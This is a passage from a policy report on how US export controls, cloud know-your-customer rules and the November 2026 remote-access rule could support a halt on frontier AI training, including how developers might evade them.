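BIS first pointed to Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips were going and who would use them. BIS also argued that if large clusters and advanced model weights spread in stages, governments would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards first. This is close to the argument for pacing that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made 18 months later, but BIS applied it only to the spread of the technology abroad. The rule did not limit how fast American developers could build, and BIS listed American leadership in AI among the interests it was protecting. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds the aim of keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

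Nvidia attacked the rule immediately, and the European Commission objected to the limits on some EU member states. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises the commercial objections that the restrictions were too broad, would weaken American companies' market position, and would let competitors fill the gap and eventually catch up. When BIS moved to rescind the rule under President Trump, it also cited harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2025).

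The objection about competitors was weak in the short run because Huawei, by the estimate Anthropic cited, produces too little computing power to have much to spare for customers abroad. The objection is stronger over a decade, since a government that expects to reach its cap has a reason to pay for an alternative supplier.

Critics fairly complained that the rule was complex. An exporter had to understand three groups of countries, several new licence exceptions, two kinds of approved operator and separate caps for countries and companies. Defenders could reply that the exceptions limited the red tape, since a hospital or university would rarely want more than 1,700 H100s in a year. BIS expected the whole rule to add only about 800 submissions.

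The European objection is harder to answer. A start-up in Warsaw could not have rented enough computing power in Frankfurt to train a model above the threshold without BIS's approval, even though both cities are in the EU single market. BIS said that countries in the favoured group had to have measures against diversion and conditions that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the allies' common interest. It did not explain why Poland, a NATO ally, failed these tests. Poland could have sought a higher cap by giving assurances, but it would have been negotiating for something that Germany received automatically.

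### Twenty-two months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and BIS issued two versions of the release. BIS "announced" a rescission in the version on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF.

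Exporters now had to decide how far to follow rules that were still in force but that nobody would enforce. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The uncertainty extended to the older headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether that test had ever had a gap. After BIS confirmed the test in May 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised companies with possible past violations to consider reporting themselves.

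On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule to replace the diffusion rule, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, concluded that it was. Commerce had argued that the release only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had suspended everyone's obligations and should have submitted the policy to Congress, which could then have voted to disapprove it. GAO also found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. The decision changed little in practice, and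 Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement.

BIS rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access. The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the entry for model weights and several licence exceptions. Licence requirements for advanced chips went back to covering countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five countries that BIS added that day.

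Two parts of the rule survived its rescission, as Morrison Foerster noted: the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, and an exception for manufacturing. The exception, as BIS wrote it in 2025, let private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train a model. A government that brought back worldwide licensing would need a similar exception to avoid delaying chips at the factories and warehouses they pass through on the way to buyers.

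### What the rule would have given a halt

If the rule had been in force when a halt began, it would not have capped Mistral, Cohere, Naver or LG. Of the developers in friendly countries named earlier, only the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was in the middle group. If BIS had approved it as an operator, it could have had 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026. The rule would therefore not have stopped foreign development, and any delay would have mostly affected countries without a leading developer.

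The rule would still have helped with enforcement. BIS would have had a record of large buyers in allied countries, even though they needed no licence. Chinese companies would also have found it harder to buy chips through front companies in places like Malaysia, because a front company could not have placed a large order without a licence or an approval.

For the rule to support a halt, BIS would first have to hold the caps constant, or lower them as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The rule raised an approved operator's cap eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 because BIS expected the American frontier to keep advancing. If American developers stopped, operators in the middle group would about a year later reach the cluster size at which the Americans had stopped, without breaking any rule.

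The exemption for allies would be harder to change. BIS could cap all 18 partners, which would seriously damage relations with them, or it could change the test for joining the favoured group. A government would then have to show that it enforced a limit on training like the American one, rather than measures against diversion. France, for example, could choose between adopting a halt and accepting a cap. The old rule set a modest precedent by offering higher caps in return for assurances, but asking a government to protect its chips is a much smaller request than asking it to restrain its own companies. The offer would be most persuasive to governments that were already considering a halt but feared that their neighbours would not join.

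The caps also applied regardless of how buyers used their chips. A country of 50 million people might want 50,000 H100s to run chatbots and hospital software, and a halt need not prevent that. The manufacturing exception shows that BIS can write a ban on training into the terms of a sale. BIS could easily add the same words to every large licence, but it would then need some way to check that buyers complied.

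The control on model weights might have been the rule's most useful part on the first day of a halt. Without it, an American company could try to get round the halt by moving its best model to a foreign partner that was free to continue training it. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence to send the weights to Abu Dhabi, which BIS would have refused by default. But it could have sent them to an allied company in London without a licence, so a version of the rule written for a halt would have to drop the exemption for allies. It would also need a threshold that tracked what models could do, because the same number of training operations produces a stronger model every year.

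A more awkward problem is that an American company under the halt could publish its weights online, and any developer abroad could then start from the most advanced American models. To prevent this, BIS would have to end its general practice of not controlling published models, or Congress would have to ban publication in the law that imposed the halt.

Even a rewritten rule would cover only chips that cross a border or change hands abroad. The largest stock of advanced chips is in the United States, and a halt would leave American developers with fewer uses for theirs. Mistral, in Paris, could rent those chips and train on them in Virginia without importing any.

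## Know-your-customer duties: what cloud providers can see and report

Opening a cloud account normally takes little more than an email address and a means of payment, and the company that opens it may not be the one that uses the chips. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, or from a reseller that buys capacity in bulk and divides it among its own customers. To keep foreign developers off American chips during a halt, providers would have to know who was behind their larger accounts. The US government first set out to require identity checks in 2021, but as of December 2026 providers still have no general duty to carry them out.

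### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented servers from American companies, used them to attack American targets, and moved to new servers before investigators could get any records. The order told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify who their foreign customers were. The term covers rented processors, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose. It doesn't cover access to a finished chatbot, so the order would not reach a developer that distils an American model by sending it questions.

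Because the Export Control Reform Act doesn't cover rented computing time, the order was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Biden used the same Act for Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI, as he told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). Under the 2023 order, providers would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to check identities and report training runs too.

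Until the department settled on its own definition, the order defined a large model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster at a single site that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A model had to meet both conditions. The second requires about 100,000 H100s, so a developer renting 50,000 could have completed 10^26 operations in 58 days without meeting the definition.

### The rule that BIS proposed

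In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme, which the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares to banks' anti-money-laundering checks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, an address, contact details, the source of payment and the locations from which the customer would use the service. It would also log the IP address and time of each later access. Providers could choose how to verify identities, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was.

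If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who held at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control". A company registered in Delaware counts as American, but the rule would have applied to its account if one of these owners was foreign. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

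The report on training runs would be due within 15 days of the deal, or of the provider learning about it. It would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer would protect the finished weights. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, gives examples. In one, an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits has to report if it has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a large model. In another, a run that began below the threshold becomes reportable partway through.

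The breadth of this reporting duty was its most useful feature for a halt. The export rules target China and a few dozen other countries, but the duty applied to every foreign person, so BIS would have learned of a large training run by Mistral as well as one by Moonshot. BIS could exempt a provider with a good anti-abuse programme from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

The proposal's "special measures" also let the Commerce Secretary bar a foreign customer or impose conditions on everyone in a foreign country, but they would have been of little use in a halt. The Secretary first had to find a pattern of "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which do not include training a large model. The Secretary also had to consult six other senior officials and publish a written finding. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said a measure would take effect 30 days after publication,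 but the text of the regulation gave providers 180 days before they had to act, long enough to finish a 100-day training run.

### What became of it

BIS never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the checks by resellers. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, so BIS could still have required American providers to check customers' identities. As of February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page that matches proposed rules with final ones, listed no final rule. Members of Congress were by then drafting bills to create the duty.

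Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a know-your-customer bill in January 2026. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules requiring identity checks. Providers would have had to alert the intelligence agencies if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category in tax law that mostly covers companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The draft's long title refers to training AI models, but the draft would have required the Commerce Secretary to cut off only customers using the service for cyberattacks.

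The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in June with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, is much milder. Current law generally forbids companies to disclose customers' records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill would let providers report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar said in the press release that it would "require" companies to verify their users' identities, but the release describes the reporting as voluntary, and the official title in U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) mentions only "exceptions for notifications". In July the bill was with the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9546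 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

Removing the legal risk of reporting is worthwhile, because someone at a provider could then lawfully alert the government if a little-known start-up in Singapore reserved 20,000 chips. But the provider would risk losing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. A halt would make reporting harder, because the provider would be looking for customers to replace American developers. The bill would also do nothing about customers from friendly countries.

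### Telling training from inference

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about what a customer is doing without reading the customer's data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers act as intermediaries for AI regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They argued that providers could use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out how much compute a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference.

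The amount of computing is the easier of the two to measure, because providers bill for it. At its full speed of 10^15 operations per second, an H100 would need 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would need 69 million. A provider can therefore rule out a run of that size on any account that has used fewer than 28 million chip-hours, or half that if the customer trains at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's speed. Very few accounts come close. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 69 million hours would cost about $140 million, which is too much to charge to a stolen credit card. Customers who spend this much usually negotiate a contract and get help from the provider's engineers, so the provider often knows what the chips are for before the job starts.

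To tell what kind of job it is, the provider has to rely on patterns:

| What the provider can observe | Large training run | Serving the public | What can blur the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and duration | One large block for weeks or months | A number that follows demand | Long reservations are cheaper, so chatbot companies make them too |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, regular exchanges across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups of chips | Training methods that need less communication |
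| Traffic with the outside | Little, apart from loading data and saving the model | Constant, and busiest when users are awake | Companies that run models only on their own documents |
| Power | High, with rises and dips across the cluster at once | Rises and falls with use | Providers or customers filling quiet hours with other work |

In conventional training, each chip processes part of the data, and all the chips then combine their results before the next step. They therefore work and pause together, which makes their total power use rise and fall sharply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on up to 16,000 H100s, described sudden swings of tens of megawatts. A provider could hardly miss such swings, even if it rented out bare machines and had no access to the software on them. Encrypting the data would not hide them either.

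A provider could probably recognise a conventional training run if the customer was not trying to hide it. Newer kinds of development are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer periodically adjusts the weights. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the chips. Models doing AI research also run mostly as inference, though with few outside users. That lack of users might look suspicious, but a drug company analysing its own laboratory records would produce much the same pattern.

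A customer could also disguise a training run by sending dummy traffic or by using a method that communicates less, such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. In their tests, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A regulator would need to know the error rate among customers trying to fool it before relying on classification, because the rate among honest customers would greatly understate the problem. Still, a developer that uses a fifth of its rented chips for dummy work has a fifth fewer for training, which is a small gain for a government that wants delay.

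Classification also can't show how good the resulting model will be. A developer that starts from the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro may need far fewer than 10^26 operations to improve it, and the training job could look like thousands of others.

### How a large customer could stay unknown

Identity checks have weaknesses. If five investors each owned 20% of a customer, none would meet the 25% ownership test, and the provider would have to rely on "substantial control", a phrase on which BIS was still asking for comments. Some companies told BIS that serious hackers would get past any identity check. ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the aim of the proposal but expected it to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). This objection is weaker for AI developers, who need thousands of chips for months and a source of money to pay for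 them, than for hackers, who need only a few servers for a week and can abandon them.

A developer could instead divide its work among several providers. If the government required checks on every account that used more than a million chip-hours, a developer that wanted to complete 10^26 operations at 40% of top speed would need about 70 accounts just under that limit, each with a plausible owner and up to $2 million to spend. Conventional training across that many sites would be very slow because the links between them carry data too slowly, though methods like DiLoCo reduce the problem. Research experiments are much easier to divide, since most don't need to exchange data. No single provider would notice anything odd. The government might notice the pattern, but only if all the providers reported to one office that could match owners and payments across accounts. The 2024 proposal did not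 require reports on customers below the training threshold.

The largest gap in the rule is its coverage of providers abroad. BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers after companies argued that the 2021 order did not extend to them. A German subsidiary of Amazon selling computing time in Frankfurt would have had no duties as a provider, although a branch of the American company would have. The rule also excluded wholly foreign providers unless they resold American capacity. Companies warned BIS that the threat of special measures would drive customers to foreign competitors. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by the Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to hold back the training reports until allied governments had adopted matching rules. That was sensible advice in 2024, when a foreign developer could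 easily take its business elsewhere. It would be less persuasive during a halt, since much of the world's spare capacity would be in American data centres, where the rule did apply.

BIS estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services, and it put the number of affected firms at between 25 and 1,837. Most of the cost at the upper end came from checking ordinary accounts and updating the programmes for doing so. The privacy objections also concerned ordinary accounts, since providers would have had to log when and from where every foreign customer signed in. Some companies asked how this would fit with European data protection law.

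A halt would need very little of the customer checking in the 2024 proposal. A researcher in Lyon who rents eight chips for a week uses 1,344 chip-hours, about a twenty-thousandth of the minimum for a run of 10^26 operations. If checks applied only above a million chip-hours, providers could skip that researcher and examine a small number of very large customers much more thoroughly than the proposal required.

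### Knowing and refusing

A provider that must identify its customers may still serve them. Under the 2024 proposal, a French developer could have trained a model of any size in Virginia as long as the provider filed a report, which BIS expected to take about 20 minutes. The US government would have learned about the run, perhaps early enough to contact the French government, but it would have had no quick way to stop it. Such reports could help with a mutual halt, because they would show whether either side's developers were training on rented American chips. To stop or delay a foreign developer, the government needs a power to refuse service, which providers can apply only to customers they have identified.

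The government has some powers of this kind, mostly aimed at China. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The President could also use the emergency powers behind the two executive orders to forbid American companies from serving a named developer, as the Treasury does when it imposes sanctions. That would be quick, but sanctioning Mistral for training a model would be as hard to defend as putting it on the Entity List.

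Congress could more simply ban everyone, whatever their nationality, from training a frontier model in a US data centre. Allies could not complain of discrimination, since OpenAI would face the same ban as Mistral, and front companies would gain nothing by hiding who owned them. But providers would have to establish what a customer was doing, which they are worse at than establishing who the customer is. A cautious version would cap the chip-hours any customer could use without an inspection. Providers would check billing records first, and traffic patterns only for the few accounts above the cap. The ban would not cover data centres in Johor or Frankfurt, where the US government would have to work through the companies that own or supply the chips.

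## Licences for remote access: the November 2026 rule

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR. It took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After the chip controls took effect in 2022, this advice left Chinese companies free to rent abroad the chips they could no longer buy.

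BIS could have limited some rentals by attaching conditions to the chip licences it granted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that BIS had not done so, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Conditions would have done little in Malaysia because most buyers there had no licence.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Carnegie. People with direct knowledge of the deals told the *Financial Times* that the work had moved steadily to places such as Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built its business by filling data centres across the region with Nvidia chips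 and selling the computing time to Chinese technology companies, TechSpot reports. US officials also suspect it of passing chips to China.

Nobody has published a reliable total. BIS itself gave no figure when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The available numbers measure different things:

- The data-centre company Introl, in *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), counts more than 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that Chinese firms reached through offshore rentals. If these were B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each, they had the computing power of some 5,200 H100s.
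- Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, according to reports that Johnson (2026) cites in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. At an assumed $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 240,000 chips.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, tracked about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and network, that is room for about two million.

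The first figure presumably covers only deals that became public. The last is far too high as an estimate of Chinese rentals, because it includes unfinished buildings and customers from all countries. Megaspeed's figure may be the most informative of the three, though some of its chips may have gone to China and some of the deals may never have been completed. SemiAnalysis also has a widely quoted figure of 1.5 gigawatts, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses it for restricted chips that ended up inside China.

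### The bill that would settle the question

The Remote Access Security Act would address the 2009 opinion by adding remote access to the activities that export law covers. BIS could then license computing time much as it licenses goods. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, arguing that China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

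Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought that this bill or a similar one would probably move forward. They wrote just after Jensen Huang, whom they considered the strongest opponent of such restrictions, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then must start again.

### Section 744.24, step by step

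Without the Act, BIS had to regulate computing time indirectly. Its new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to the chips, and whether a licence is needed depends on who will use them. For example, if an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka, and ByteDance plans to rent half of them, the licence requirement depends partly on ByteDance's planned use.

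According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips in both tiers of 3A090, the computers and boards that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory. It also excludes chips below both tiers, such as the H20, so ByteDance could rent any number of those chips in Osaka.

The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge", when it makes the sale, that the chips will go to a data centre giving a Chinese company significant access. As elsewhere in the Export Administration Regulations, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership, which in effect creates a know-your-customer duty for one part of the cloud market. Indirect access also counts, so the rule still applies if ByteDance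 rents through a reseller. BIS already applied the same headquarters test to chip sales.

Access is significant if the chips' aggregate TPP exceeds 12,000,000. ByteDance's thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million, so the sale needs a licence. It is less clear how to count several small customers. BIS describes access by "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster writes of access by "companies" and advises firms to raise the question of how access is added up in their comments to BIS.

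**Linked data centres.** The rule counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 of ByteDance's chips in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo if it runs the two sites as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

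**Changes of use.** Suppose instead that the Japanese company buys the chips for a local bank, and ByteDance takes over the bank's contract a year later. The company then needs a licence to serve ByteDance above the threshold, even though the chips have not moved, because such a change already counts as a transfer. The requirement also applies to an owner that bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

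**Section 744.24 has no de minimis exemption.** The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. With such an exemption, a Japanese manufacturer might have put American chips into a large, expensive system of its own and argued that their share of its value was below the limit.

No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that selects products for shoppers or videos for viewers. BIS said that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommendations. It is also an obvious weak point, because a cluster that ranks videos in the evening can train a language model overnight, and the operator would have to notice the change.

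BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it can approve some Chinese rentals and refuse others. If the US wanted to offer China something in return for a mutual halt, these licences would be easier to grant and take back than shipments of chips.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must end the service or "face future export restrictions".

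### What 760 chips can do

At the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

If a Chinese developer rented that many for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and used them at 40% of their top speed, it would get

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a fortieth of 10^26, the level at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. On such a cluster, the developer would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold allows far fewer of the newer B200 chips, about 330, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

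The threshold is strict by the standard of earlier rules. The diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have let a buyer in Malaysia purchase more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. The threshold keeps a Chinese company from renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model from scratch, but allows it to train smaller models and test ideas. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the final training of V3, then one of the best open-weight models, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which have much the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A cluster of 760 would deliver as many chip-hours in about five months, and at $2 per chip-hour the bill would be $5.6 million. Better algorithms should make the same amount of computing go further today.

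### Five countries where nearly every buyer needs a licence

The second half of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the number of chips or who the final customers are. This burdens a local data-centre operator much more than the first half does, because the operator has to wait for permission even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

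According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are excluded from the country requirement, subject to monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with chips without a licence, whereas a French or Malaysian competitor cannot. The exclusion covers only the country requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft supplied the data centre in order to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance.

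This arrangement favours American cloud companies, and over time they will probably own a larger share of the region's chips. That would help a government enforcing a halt, because it can give orders to Microsoft under American law but has to influence a Malaysian operator through the supply of new chips. BIS would also learn from the reports how much computing power American companies were installing in the five countries. For everyone else, BIS could add the training ban discussed earlier to each licence.

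BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Penalties could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. These threats could persuade a government to inspect its data centres, though it may be reluctant if it has spent years courting the companies that built them.

### What the rule would leave open during a halt

The rule has no effect on developers outside the D:5 countries and Macau. Mistral could rent 100,000 H100s in Frankfurt during a US halt, and the Technology Innovation Institute could do the same from Abu Dhabi, without triggering section 744.24. To cover them, BIS would have to replace the headquarters test with an end-use control on training, as described earlier. BIS could keep much of the remaining text, including the provisions on linked sites, resellers and changes of use, so some of the drafting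 problems of a halt are already solved. But allied governments would object to the end-use control far more strongly than China's neighbours have to the present rule.

Chips inside the United States are also outside the rule. An export has to leave the country, and a "transfer (in-country)" takes place within a foreign one, so keeping a server in Virginia is neither. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Carnegie thought that some were probably doing this, but had much less information about it. It suggested that most preferred third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

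That preference may weaken now that the route through third countries is harder. A halt would weaken it further by freeing American computing capacity. The House committee on China welcomed the rule under the heading *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but the loophole is still open for chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close it, since a law about access can apply wherever the chip is.

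A developer could also rent below the threshold at many unconnected sites. Assembling 10,000 H100s would take 14 sites, each charging about $3.3 million for 90 days. If the developer connected the 14 clusters over the internet to train one model, BIS could argue that the clusters were linked, but no single operator would necessarily know. As with the divided cloud accounts described earlier, the threshold hinders large training runs much more than separate experiments, so a rule for a halt would need to count everything one customer rents across all sites.

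The rule can cover chips from non-American companies. For example, a processor designed by a European firm and made by TSMC would normally come under US law through the foreign direct product rule. The exception is a chip made without listed American technology or equipment. BIS would also struggle to apply the rule to a Chinese-made chip in a Chinese-owned data centre abroad, even if the chip was made with American equipment, because neither the chipmaker nor the data centre's owner would be likely to ask for a licence.

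Ninety days' notice is reasonable for a business winding up a contract, but during a halt it would be long enough for a tenant with 32,000 H100s to complete 10^26 operations. A government that wanted to use section 744.24 to enforce a halt would have to shorten the notice to days, which is feasible because an operator can end remote access in minutes. Washington could not cut off chips in a Chinese data centre this way, so it benefits from Chinese dependence on rentals.

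The present rule reduces that dependence. Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues. It is not obvious how they would run them overseas, since section 744.24 applies to running models as well as training them. For example, a non-Chinese company could download a model such as Kimi and serve it to its own customers.

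Gear Live recounts a related objection from Carnegie that rentals of American-linked computing power let US agencies see something of what Chinese firms are building. If Chinese developers moved to domestic data centres, Washington would lose that information, which could help it verify a mutual halt. The objection is strongest for a government that expects to negotiate. If the aim is only delay, the computing power that Chinese developers lose in the coming year probably matters more than what American officials could learn by watching them use it.

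### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also made statements about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". The operators have good arguments on their side, because BIS had said twice that computing time was outside the EAR, and its May 2026 guidance let genuine operators keep using their chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that most of the Malaysian trade was a system that the US government chose.

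BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips for Chinese companies. It would have a better case against an operator that bought chips for a building designed around one Chinese tenant than against a general cloud provider that happened to win a Chinese customer.

The dispute affects how much power BIS has over clusters that are already running. If an operator neither buys chips nor changes its customers, it is hard to identify a new transfer that would need a licence. This may be why BIS threatened "future export restrictions" for those who miss the February deadline, rather than declaring continued service a violation. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs and a tenant willing to pay more during a halt. Even that operator would still depend on American suppliers for repairs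 and software.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before BIS had ruled on any dispute. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

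These effects are large for a rule that still lets sellers apply for licences and gave qualifying shipments already in transit a 30-day exemption. They suggest that manufacturers and lenders can restrict supply faster than BIS can process applications. However, the rule was not the only cause. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and any bank with a loan to a similar business had reason to be nervous. Orders may also have been delayed rather than lost, so much of the $12.58 billion could return if BIS approves most applications in the spring.

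It is uncertain whether BIS will enforce the rule strictly. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the agency's capacity, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. BIS has to find out who is using computers housed in privately owned buildings abroad, and it depends heavily on operators to tell it. An operator that asks its customers few questions will have less to report, although it cannot use deliberate ignorance as a defence.

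The Commerce Department's support for the rule is also in some doubt. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted it "to the bitter end". He inferred this from the department's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. An agency with these reservations could approve many licences without breaking its own rule. A president who had just imposed a halt would presumably give the department clearer instructions.

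Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A lawful buyer in Japan or the United States might buy them. But a Chinese developer that has just lost its rented cluster would have good reason to pay more, and a dealer willing to ignore the licence requirement could ship the servers to China.

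## Smuggling and the means of detecting it

Dealers have smuggled chips into China since soon after the first chip controls. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the smuggling as limited but said it might grow because Chinese demand was rising while the United States restricted supply. It did grow, and by November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. During a halt, smugglers might bring in enough chips for a Chinese developer to train a frontier model after every legal source had closed.

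### Estimating a hidden trade

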